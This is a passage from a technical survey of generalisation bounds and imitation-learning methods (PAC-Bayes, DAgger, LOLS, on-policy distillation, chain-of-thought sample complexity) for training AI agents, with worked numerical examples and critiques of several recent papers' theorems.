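KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(π)/P(π)) over policies drawn from Q. If P spreads its probability evenly over N policies and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln N, and the resulting bound is close to the union bound.

For a neural network, P can be a bell curve around each pretrained weight, and Q a bell curve of the same width, s, around each trained weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2s², a formula that does not include the number of weights. With 10,000 problems, a distance of 10s gives a divergence of 50 and a margin of about 5.6 points, while a distance of 200s gives a divergence of 20,000 and a margin of 100 points. A bound of 100% or more on a failure rate is called vacuous because it would hold for any policy. A larger s reduces the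 divergence, but the guarantee applies to the network with noise of size s added to its weights, and too much noise makes the network useless.

The divergence has to compare distributions over whole policies, not over single answers. Suppose the problems are yes-or-no questions from an enormous bank, and a policy has memorised the answers to its 10,000 training questions and tosses a coin for the rest. It never fails on the training questions but fails half the time on new ones, a gap of 50 points. If the prior tosses a coin for every question, the divergence is 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,930, and the PAC-Bayes margin is 59 points, which covers the gap. On any single question, the memorising policy's answer diverges from the coin toss by at most ln 2, or 0.69. Putting 0.69 into the formula would give a margin of less than 3 points, far smaller than the actual gap.

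### Compressing a language model

A compression bound applies the description-length formula to a network that developers have compressed into few bits, for instance by training only a few adjustable numbers and rounding them. Lotfi and colleagues used this method in 2023 to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. In 2024 they extended it to Llama 2 with 70 billion weights by counting tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. This helps because there are many more tokens than documents. At 2 bits per weight the model takes 140 billion bits, so with a trillion data points the margin is roughly 22% of the range of the loss. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses a theorem that allows each token to depend on those before it.

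These bounds limit the average loss in predicting the next token. The 2024 bound covers only new continuations of contexts in the training text, not new documents. Neither bound guarantees how often an agent will complete a task. An agent that writes one wrong token in a command and deletes a user's files can have almost the same average next-token loss as an agent that gets the command right.

Zhu, Alur and Kang give non-vacuous bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These bounds are closer to what a developer wants to know because the reward scores a whole answer. But samples of problems are far smaller than collections of tokens. With 10,000 problems, the bound is vacuous if describing everything that fine-tuning changed takes more than about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. A useful guarantee from the training sample requires a much shorter description. Developers can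 avoid this limit by testing the finished policy on fresh problems.

### Networks that set a solver's parameters

The policies in *Learning to Branch* use one weight, μ, for every problem, although the best μ differs from one kind of problem to another. In 2024 Cheng, Khalife and colleagues analysed a more flexible approach, in which a neural network takes each integer program as input and outputs the solver's parameters for it. When they used this approach to choose cuts in branch-and-cut, it produced smaller trees than earlier data-driven methods.

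The sample complexity again comes from counting regions, this time in the space of network weights. For a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), W weights, L layers and U units, and a solver whose cost has k boundaries, the pseudo-dimension is of order

W × (L log U + log k)

For path-wise branching with 100 variables, log₂ k is about 5,600, so a small network with 20,000 weights has a pseudo-dimension of around 110 million. Even with a leading constant of 1, a margin of a tenth of H would require about 11 billion problems, compared with 560,000 for a single μ. The bound covers the worst case, and the network may do well with far fewer problems, but the theorem would not guarantee that.

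### When only a few tools matter

An agent with a catalogue of 10,000 tools has an enormous number of possible policies, but perhaps only five of the tools help with the problems it meets. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, builds a guarantee on this. The policy has a separate list of weights for each tool, which it uses to score the tool in the current context, and it favours small sets of tools with high total scores. Training minimises a convex substitute for the true cost, plus a penalty on the size of each tool's list. The penalty sets the lists for most useless tools to zero. If k out of M tools matter, the policy's expected reward falls short of that of the best sparse policy by at most a constant times

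k √( ln M / T )

where T is the number of recorded steps. Suppose k is 5 and the constant is 1. A shortfall of 0.05 then takes about 92,000 steps for 10,000 tools and 138,000 for a million, so a much larger catalogue needs only half as much data again.

Majumdar leaves the constant unspecified, so there is no number to compare with the trivial bound. It includes a factor of 32 from the proof, which is squared in the step count and would alone raise it from 92,000 to 94 million. It also depends on two demanding assumptions. The first, restricted strong convexity, requires the training objective to curve noticeably whenever the weights of a few tools change, which can fail if two tools are near-duplicates. The second requires small changes in the scores to cause only small changes in reward. This is plausible if the agent picks tools at random in proportion to their scores, but not if it always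 picks the highest-scoring tool. A tiny change in the scores can then send the agent down a different path, just as a tiny change in μ can make a search tree grow enormously. Because T counts steps that depend on one another, the theorem also requires averages over those steps to converge quickly.

The proof that the method identifies exactly the right tools also has a gap. The proof requires a quantity to be below the penalty strength λ, but only shows that it is at most (2 − 3α/4)λ, a bound that is never below 1.25λ because α cannot exceed 1. A stronger penalty would probably fix this.

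The theory describes the language model with one number, ε_b, which is the largest error in the beliefs about the environment that the model forms from the history. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the other constants set to 1, this error adds 400 × ε_b to the bound. The highest possible return is 20, so an error of 0.05 makes the bound vacuous.

Majumdar also proves that without sparsity the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of tools, M, and argues that this explains why agents steered only by prompts are unstable. The lower bound applies to a learner that estimates unrelated weights for the M tools from scratch. A pretrained model that can read the tools' descriptions starts with much more information, so the explanation does not follow.

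### Reasoning length and tool-call depth

Gan and colleagues set out to explain why the length of a model's reasoning settles at a certain level during reinforcement learning. They propose that short chains underfit and long ones overfit. For the second half of the argument, they bound the expected gap between training and new problems by

C √( K ln A / 2n )

where C is the largest possible loss, K the average number of tokens in a chain and A the size of the vocabulary. They start from a sound theorem by Xu and Raginsky, in which the place of K ln A belongs to the mutual information between the trained policy and the sample, a measure of how much the policy reveals about its training problems. Gan and colleagues then assume that this information cannot exceed what one chain of reasoning can carry.

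That assumption is false in general. The memorising policy answers each question with one of two words, so K is 1 and A is 2. With 10,000 questions, the bound is 0.6 points, but the true gap is 50 points because the policy has stored 10,000 answers, even though it gives only one at a time.

The paper does not compute a value for the bound, and the value would often be vacuous. Its training runs used up to 50 batches of 128, or at most 6,400 problems, and the Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. With these figures and C equal to 1, the bound exceeds 100% when chains average more than about 1,070 tokens. The experiments allowed up to 2,048 tokens for some models and about 8,200 for others.

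A second theorem in the paper treats reasoning as noisy descent on a smooth surface. It depends on the surface's curvature and dimension, which Gan and colleagues do not measure. They find that reasoning chains settle at longer lengths on harder mathematics problems and at shorter lengths in larger models, and that five training algorithms lead to similar lengths. These findings concern length, not the gap between performance on training problems and on new ones. Reinforcement learning responds to reward on the training problems, which does not include that gap, so it is unclear why overfitting would make the length settle. Gan and colleagues describe the classical bounds as a conceptual proxy, because reinforcement learning generates its own data, which change during training.

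Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, analyse vision-language models that use tools. They bound the difference between a policy's expected reward on the distribution it trained on and on a different target distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

√( 2 KL(target‖source) / n ) + D √( d ln(n/δ) / n ) + 2D / √G

D is the maximum depth of nested tool calls, d is an "effective dimension", and G is the number of answers sampled for each prompt during training. The argument that complexity grows only in proportion to D depends crucially on the assumptions that D is small and that tools respond deterministically.

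The first term cannot be right, because it shrinks as n grows, and more training problems do not bring the source and target distributions closer together. Suppose 90% of the source problems are of kind A, 90% of the target problems are of kind B, and the policy solves only kind A. Its expected reward is 0.9 on the source and 0.1 on the target, however many problems it trained on. An intermediate step in the paper correctly gives the term without n. The proof also uses the divergence between the trained and original models' answers, where PAC-Bayes requires a divergence between distributions over policies. This mistake gives the memorising policy a margin of under 3 points.

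Adams and colleagues report predicted gaps well below the trivial bound, but these cannot come from the theorem. They predict a gap of 0.062 at depth 3, yet the theorem's last term alone is 0.75 for G = 64, the largest group they tested. That term would fall to 0.062 only with a group of about 9,400. Their predictions also fall with depth, from 0.093 at depth 1 to 0.062 at depth 3, whereas the middle term more than doubles when computed from the effective dimensions in the same table. For a real model with 7 billion weights, they put d at about 1% of the parameter count, or 70 million if all the weights are counted. The middle term would then be about 100 even with a million training prompts, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

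In the synthetic experiments, the gap was smaller at greater depth, falling from 0.135 without tools to 0.037 at depth 3. Tools may well help policies transfer, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Judging steps with labels from formal proofs

Some systems use a second model, a process reward model, to judge each reasoning step. It can be trained on steps that Z3 and Isabelle, two programs for checking formal logic and proofs, have labelled as right or wrong. In an earlier project, FOVER, models trained this way also became better at judging ordinary mathematics and reasoning in plain language. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain this with a PAC-Bayes bound. They bound the model's error on new tasks by its error on the training steps plus five non-negative terms: the rate of wrong labels, a distance D between the training steps and the steps in the new tasks,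 a multiple of D that depends on how sharply the model's scores can change, a PAC-Bayes margin, and a measure of the complexity of the model class.

The explanation of transfer depends on D, the total variation distance between formal and ordinary steps, being small. If a classifier could tell the two kinds of step apart 95% of the time, given equal numbers of each, D would be at least 0.9 and the bound on the error would be at least 90%. A classifier could probably do even better, because steps in formal logic look so unlike everyday reasoning. D reflects every difference between the two kinds of text, including those that don't affect whether the model judges a step correctly.

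Rahman and Alsharari report bounds between 0.152 and 0.320, all clearly non-vacuous. They do not report the divergence, the complexity or the sharpness of the scores, and the reported values contradict the theorem. For D = 0.30, the reported bound is 0.252, which is smaller than D alone. In another table, omitting a term increases the reported gap between the bound and the actual error from 2.3 to as much as 4.1, but removing a non-negative term can only lower the bound. The theorem also treats the labelled steps as independent draws, although many come from the same chain of reasoning.

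### Searching for formal proofs

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) studies agents that build a proof step by step while a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks each step. As in branch and bound, a poor choice wastes time but cannot lead to a false result being accepted. The paper analyses the probability that an agent finishes a proof within B steps, averaged over the distribution of theorems.

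At each step, the agent scores the available actions and takes the one with the highest score. The ideal score is the probability of finishing in time if the agent takes that action and then plays perfectly. Suppose that with b steps left every score is within ε_b of the ideal. The best action's true value is at most its score plus ε_b. The chosen action has at least as high a score, and its true value is at most ε_b below that score, so the choice loses at most 2ε_b. Over the whole search, the agent's chance of success is below the best possible by at most

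2 × (ε₁ + … + ε_B)

This argument is sound and applies to any agent whose scores are accurate enough, but such scores are hard to learn. With 40 steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points requires every score to be within 0.0006 of the ideal, and the bound is vacuous if the scores are off by 0.0125.

Sonoda and colleagues show that if similar states and actions have similar scores, the statistical part of the error shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the space of relevant states and actions. With d = 10, halving this part of the error takes 4,096 times as much data. If the constants are 1, getting below the vacuous level for 40 steps takes about 40 million examples with d = 2 and 7 × 10²² with d = 10. They report no measured values for the dimension, the constants, or the error that remains if no available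 score function matches the ideal.

The theorem also requires training labels that equal the ideal score on average. The suggested way to get them is to take an action, let some procedure continue the proof, and record whether the proof succeeds. But the average of these labels is that procedure's chance of success, which is lower than the ideal score unless the procedure already chooses steps optimally.

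Search can greatly weaken the requirement on the scores. If the agent explores the k highest-scoring actions at each step instead of one, it loses the best action only when more than k actions are nearly tied. Sonoda and colleagues show that if such ties are rare enough, the loss depends on the sum of ε_b^(β+1), where a larger β means fewer near-ties. With β = 1, 40 steps and errors of 0.03, this sum is 0.036, while the bound for an agent that follows only the top-scoring action is a vacuous 2.4. The improvement assumes that the search can keep all k candidates at every node. Experiments on actual provers would be needed to establish whether near-ties are that rare.

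## Learning individual steps from demonstrations

A policy trained only on the final score of each run gets one number for perhaps hundreds of choices. Developers can give it much more guidance if a reference policy, too slow or expensive to deploy, can show it what to do at each step. Learning to search is a family of methods that break a hard problem into a sequence of small choices and train a classifier, a model that picks one option from a list, to choose as the reference policy would. Most of their guarantees limit how much worse the learned policy performs than the reference, so it can meet them and still perform poorly if the reference is poor.

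*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) developed the approach for answers with many linked parts. To label each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, the classifier goes from left to right and takes its earlier labels as input when it picks the next one. Training sentences come with correct labels, so the reference policy picks the correct label for each word. For cut selection, the reference policy could be a solver that tries every cut and keeps the best.

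### One per cent error on recorded runs

The simplest method is plain imitation, or behaviour cloning. Developers record the reference's runs and train the learner to predict the action at each step. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model on recorded runs is an example. Let ε be the learner's average error rate per step on the reference's runs. Even if ε is only 1%, the learner may make errors more often in use, because its own choices determine what it sees next. After a mistake it may reach a state (everything the policy can see at that point) that the reference never visited, and ε doesn't limit its error rate there.

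*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these compounding errors lead to a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose that the reference is deterministic and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost of a run of T steps is at most T.

1. Let the learner and the reference work on the same problem with the same random numbers. Their runs are identical until the learner first picks a different action.
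2. Until then, the learner is in states that the reference also visits, so its error rates on the recorded runs apply. They add up to Tε over the run. By the union bound, the probability of any disagreement is at most Tε.
3. A run with a disagreement costs at most T more than the reference's run.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 25, half of the highest possible cost. Some problems reach it. For example, a learner that errs half the time on the first step and never afterwards has an average error rate of 1%. If a wrong first step adds a cost of 1 at every step, the expected extra cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25.

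Errors can also compound when they are spread evenly. Daumé and colleagues give an example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a classifier predicts a sequence of binary labels, each from the one before. It errs 1% of the time in training, where it receives the correct previous label. In use it receives its own previous prediction, so one error makes the following labels wrong until a second error flips them back. Over 50 labels it makes 9.4 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 if it always received the correct previous label. On very long sequences it gets about half the labels wrong.

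### Training on the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects training examples from the states that the learner itself reaches. In the first round, the expert acts and the learner trains on the expert's runs. In each later round, the learner acts, the expert labels every state visited with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. The expert may also take some of the steps in early rounds, while the learner still performs poorly. DAgger needs an expert that is available throughout training and can advise on states it would never have reached itself.

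To bound the learner's cost, imagine a series of hybrid runs in which the learner takes the first k steps and the expert takes the rest. With k = 0 the run is the expert's, and with k = T it is the learner's. Raising k by one changes who takes a single step, at a state the learner has reached, and the expert finishes the run either way. If both would choose the same action, the cost stays the same. Otherwise it rises by at most some amount u. Adding up the T changes gives an extra cost of at most

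u × T × ε′

where ε′ is the learner's average error rate on the states that it visits itself. With T = 50, ε′ = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.5. The value u = 1 is right if the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, and u stays small if the expert can recover from a slip within a few steps. If one wrong step can ruin a run, as when an agent deletes the files it was supposed to edit, u can be as large as T. The bound is then 25 again.

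The figures 25 and 0.5 come from error rates on different states, so they do not show that DAgger is 50 times better than plain imitation. Kääriäinen's classifier has an ε of 1% on correct sequences but an ε′ of about 19% on the sequences it produces itself. The DAgger formula, 50ε′, therefore gives about 9.4 mistakes, which is how many the classifier actually makes. Training would have to reduce ε′ to 1% to bring that number down to 0.5.

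The same distinction matters when developers test a policy. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per problem, a run is scored 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, and the agent disagrees with the expert on 1% of the steps in 1,000 recorded expert runs. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that its step error on the expert's states is at most 5.3%. Turning this into a guarantee about the agent's own runs requires multiplying by 50, which puts the limit on extra failures above 100%. If developers instead run the agent on 1,000 new problems, the same inequality gives its failure rate to within 4.3 percentage points, with no assumption about how errors spread.

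### What "no-regret" means

The proof for DAgger treats training as a game over many rounds. In each round the learner commits to a policy and then observes that policy's loss, which here is its error rate on the states it visits. The learner's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in the class, chosen in hindsight. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, for any sequence of losses.

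A no-regret learner can still err 30% of the time if no policy in its class matches the expert on more than 70% of the collected states. The no-regret property is useful because at least one policy in the learner's sequence must do as well as the average. For DAgger, this gives a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected in training.

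This version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. Suitable linear models satisfy the convexity condition, but large neural networks generally do not. Finite data adds a margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the error rate, where n is the total number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 runs, however many steps each run has. The runs are not independent, because each policy depends on earlier data, so Ross and colleagues use a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences of dependent terms.

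In the DAgger experiments, a simple controller learned to steer a kart on a floating race track. With plain imitation, more laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not include recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where only the previous letter depends on the learner's choices, and DAgger got 85.5% of characters right, against 83.6% for plain imitation.

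### When some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. A policy that drives straight off the cliff might agree with the expert very often, because the expert would keep the wheel straight while the car falls.

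Their method, AggreVaTe, trains on costs instead. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step, tries some action there, and then the expert finishes the run. The cost from that step onwards becomes one training example, so each example takes a whole run, whereas DAgger gets one from every step. The expert must also be able to act from any state the learner reaches, and the cost must be measurable. In the long run, the learner's extra cost is at most T times the average amount by which the cost of the best policy in the class exceeds the lowest available cost at a step. The bound has no separate factor u, because the costs already reflect how serious each mistake is.

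AggreVaTe can fail if the expert is much more skilled than any policy in the class. Suppose the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, but the learner can only manage a longer, safer road. AggreVaTe estimates the cost of each action by having the expert finish the run, so the narrow road looks better, and the learner takes it and falls.

SEARN, Daumé and colleagues' 2009 algorithm, also trains on costs. At each state in a run, it tries every available action, lets the current policy finish and records the loss. The current policy begins as the reference, and each round mixes in a little of the newly trained classifier until the reference's share is negligible. If ℓ is the average loss of the classifiers, the final policy's loss exceeds the reference's by at most 2Tℓ ln T plus a term that becomes small for large T. For T = 50, the theorem requires almost a million rounds. Daumé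 and colleagues call the theorem's settings pessimistic and in practice choose settings by testing on separate data.

The bounds for SEARN, DAgger and AggreVaTe all compare the learner with the reference, so they are of little use if the reference is poor. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, address this with an algorithm called LOLS. The learner takes the first part of each run, and LOLS then tries every action at the next step. To finish the run, it uses the reference with probability β and the learner otherwise. Its guarantee limits a weighted sum:

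β × (learner's loss − reference's loss) + (1 − β) × (total possible gain from changing one step) ≤ Tδ

The possible gain is how much the learner could improve by using another policy from the class at one step and keeping its own choices elsewhere, added up over the T steps. The term δ is the average training error per step. If the reference is good, the first part keeps the learner close to it. If the reference is poor, the learner can beat it, which makes the first part negative and allows the possible gain to be large. So the learner either does about as well as the reference and has little to gain from changing single steps, or does substantially better than the reference.

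A policy that no single change can improve may still be far from the best, and even such a policy can be hard to find. Chang and colleagues construct problems on which any method that changes one step at a time needs on the order of 2^T updates to find such a policy, or about 10¹⁵ for T = 50.

They also tested the algorithms on parsing, where the learner predicts which other word in the sentence each word depends on, called its parent. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct parent.

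| Who starts and finishes the training runs | Optimal reference | Mediocre reference | Arbitrary legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference starts, reference finishes | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Learner starts, reference finishes | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner starts, either finishes (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner starts, learner finishes | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| SEARN | 84.0 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

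LOLS scored only about one point lower when the reference policy made arbitrary legal moves. This was possible because the training sentences came with correct parses, so the loss at the end of each run was accurate whether the learned policy or the reference policy had finished it. An agent developer without a reliable score for finished runs would not have this advantage.

### Plain imitation with log loss

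For more than a decade, the T²ε bound was a standard argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the argument is weaker than it seemed. They analysed plain imitation with log loss, the usual loss in SFT, which is −ln p when the learner gives probability p to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits whole runs even though it processes them one step at a time.

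The T²ε argument estimates how many runs contain a disagreement by adding up T step errors. Foster and colleagues bound the share of such runs directly. The learner and a deterministic expert behave identically up to their first disagreement, so this share is the same along the learner's runs as along the expert's, and the proof can switch between them without an extra factor of T. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

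8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of policies in the class and n the number of recorded expert runs. For a million policies, R = 1 and 95% confidence, about 2,800 expert runs guarantee a success rate within 5 points of the expert's. This holds for runs of 5 steps or 500. Unlike the step error on recorded runs, it is a guarantee about the learner's own runs, and it depends on the following assumptions.

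- The policy class contains the expert.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it had separate parameters for each step, ln N would grow in proportion to T.
- R does not grow with the horizon. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T.
- The expert is deterministic. With a randomised expert, the shortfall shrinks in general only as 1/√n, and if R = T the number of runs needed can grow as T².

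When training can change all the weights of a large language model, ln N is so large that the bound is vacuous, as with the union bound.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, no interactive method can improve on the log-loss bound for every policy class. Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one construction, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step, so DAgger can learn the correction instead of the complicated rule that plain imitation has to learn. In experiments on a walking simulation and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not increase significantly with the horizon. It did increase on a task of closing brackets in the correct order, probably because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

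The first assumption often fails when a small language model imitates a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the error can then depend on the horizon again. They measure the distance between two policies as the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole runs. Even if some policy in the class is at distance ε² from the expert, log-loss training can pick one at a distance of order Tε². With ε² = 0.001 and T = 500, that is of order 0.5. Any method that minimises a sum of losses over steps, including the usual interactive methods, has the same worst-case growth. Other methods avoid this growth in principle but take too much computation to be practical.

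*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related practical problem, the "small model learnability gap". Small models do not consistently benefit from the long reasoning of strong teachers and can learn more from the shorter reasoning of weaker teachers.

### Correcting language model agents on their own runs

Researchers still train agents with SFT on a stronger model's runs. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trains small reasoning models this way and reports that they can learn a long-horizon policy from the teacher's actions without its written reasoning. Since 2025, however, many researchers have returned to DAgger's idea of training on the states the student reaches.

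Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the student start a software task and hand it to the expert at a random turn. In one run, the expert found and fixed a bug that the student had failed to find in 29 turns. The expert finishes every run, so unit tests can filter out failures, and the student trains only on the expert's part. Relative to plain imitation, this raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Lauffer and colleagues note that the method does not inherit DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because not all the states come from the student.

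*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher gives its own action at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student learns to reproduce it. Li and colleagues compared this with other methods on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the same agent software for every method. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

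| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher alternate at random (DAgger-style) | 27.3 | 29.8 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement, and the DAgger-style method adds 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller gaps could be chance, although the trained students rank in the same order at both sizes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is unfair because that method used only 293 training tasks, while the others used 2,338.

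Li and colleagues also looked for compounding errors directly, by measuring how far the 4B student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's on the student's own runs. With SFT, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10.

In on-policy distillation, the fourth method in the table, the student takes every action. The teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in the student's run. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the tokens to which the teacher assigned high probability and less likely to produce the others. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are not available for many commercial models. The teacher must also be given the same context the student had. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026)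 points out that an agent's memory system may rewrite its history between steps, so the teacher may score a token in the wrong context.

Plain on-policy distillation can produce large gains. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026), it raised a 2-billion-parameter student's success rate from 15.1% to 58.0% on simulated household tasks, from 17.6% to 35.7% on shopping and from 3.1% to 23.7% on science experiments. But an 8-billion-parameter student with a different teacher got slightly worse on household tasks and shopping. That teacher was a poor reference because, acting alone, it did worse than the untrained student on both.

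Researchers disagree about why the method falls short on long runs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that the teacher's feedback can become less reliable as tool errors accumulate. To test a similar explanation, Zhao and Yu let the teacher take over at the states where it disagreed most with an untrained student. From these states, the teacher succeeded more often than the student had, by 44.2% to 39.9% on household tasks and 27.5% to 18.6% on science experiments. The states were therefore not beyond the teacher's ability, although it still failed in most cases.

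Zhao and Yu blame the scoring, because the teacher rates each token without seeing how the run ends, and one more search or check usually looks reasonable. The trained student kept checking and ran out of turns in a third of the household and science tasks and more than half of the shopping tasks. This resembles the weakness that AggreVaTe was designed to fix, since agreement with an expert does not measure how an action affects the rest of the run. Zhao and Yu show the teacher a successful continuation while it scores, then train it to give the same scores without one. With one training run per combination, students trained with this teacher beat the best of three other methods in all 12 combinations of teacher, student and environment, by 12.8 points on average.

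One of those rival methods, from *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), lets the teacher act briefly at points of high disagreement and checks whether the student then continues better. The paper reports consistent gains on the same three environments, but in Zhao and Yu's tests the method beat plain on-policy distillation in only 5 of the 12 combinations. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mixes teacher turns into the student's runs and reports its largest gains on long tasks. *ToolOPD* (2026) gives more weight to the actions that affect the outcome and reports gains over its baselines.

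## Learning chains of reasoning, longer problems and verifiers

Recorded runs include every step, but many datasets contain only problems and final answers. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares how many examples a learner needs in each case. In its model, a policy reads the text so far and appends one token, repeating this T times. The last token is the answer, and the tokens generated before it are the chain of thought. The policies are deterministic, and one policy in a known class produced all the training data. The learner picks any policy in that class that reproduces the full chains, or just the answers if the chains are not given. In both cases, the learned policy is tested only on its final answers.

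### What a full chain adds

For a class of N policies, Joshi and colleagues give the same guarantee for both kinds of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new problems is at most ε if the number of sampled problems is at least

2 (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million policies, an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 670 problems, whether the answer takes 5 tokens or 5,000. T does not appear in the formula because N policies define at most N ways of turning problems into answers, however many steps each takes. The formula divides by ε, whereas the union bound divided by ε², because the learner chooses a policy that gets every sampled problem right. A policy with an error rate above ε gets all n sampled problems right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

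When the class is infinite, learning from final answers can require more examples than learning from full chains. Suppose every token is 0 or 1, and let d be the VC dimension, the counterpart of the pseudo-dimension for yes-or-no outputs. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For a fixed accuracy, learning from full chains requires on the order of d log T examples, while learning from final answers can require on the order of dT. In some classes, a learner given fewer than dT/2 final answers has an error rate of at least 25% with probability at least 80%.

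A chain of T tokens gives T examples of what the policy writes after a known text. Without the chain, the texts the policy received at the intermediate steps are unknown. Each problem has up to about 2^T possible texts, and the sample complexity depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows in proportion to T.

This advantage depends on using the same policy at every step, because every token in the chain is then evidence about the same parameters. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for plain imitation also depended on using the same policy throughout. In an earlier model that Malach proposed in 2023, each step has its own policy, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even with full chains.

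Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log T for training on full chains, so the number of examples needed does not depend on T for any class of finite VC dimension. The constant in their general bound can grow exponentially with d, but for linear policies it is only proportional to d. For training on final answers alone, they show that the number of examples can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. They also prove that no single dimension, like the VC dimension, can both identify the classes where this number grows more slowly than T and bound its growth.

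In one example, each policy stores an infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the sequence, the policy writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. This class of policies has VC dimension 1. A policy can write 1 after each of two different texts only if its sequence begins with both. The longer text then already contains the bit that follows the shorter one, so the two outputs cannot take all four combinations of values.

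Suppose T is 1,000, every sequence starts with 1,000 zeros followed by random bits, and the problems are strings of 1 to 1,000 zeros, all equally likely. The answer to a string of k zeros is bit k + 1,000 of the sequence. The 1,000 answers are therefore unrelated, and a learner that sees only answers has to memorise them. If it guesses on problems it has not seen, it needs about 2,300 examples to reduce its expected error to 5%. A full chain that starts from k zeros shows bits k + 1 to k + 1,000, which include the answers to all the shorter problems, so a learner that sees full chains needs only nine to reach the same expected error.

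Full chains can also make learning computationally feasible. Joshi and colleagues study policies that write 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. A learner can find suitable weights from full chains by linear programming. Under a hardness assumption that follows from standard cryptographic ones, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these policies from final answers alone.

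### Measuring the information in a chain

The guarantee for N policies gives full chains no advantage, although they often help even when the class is finite. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, explain the difference by measuring how well chains expose wrong policies. Take a policy whose final answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of problems, and let A be the probability that it matches the true policy on both the chain and the answer. The chain-of-thought information, I, is the smallest value of −ln A among all such policies. The number of examples needed is then

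(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I

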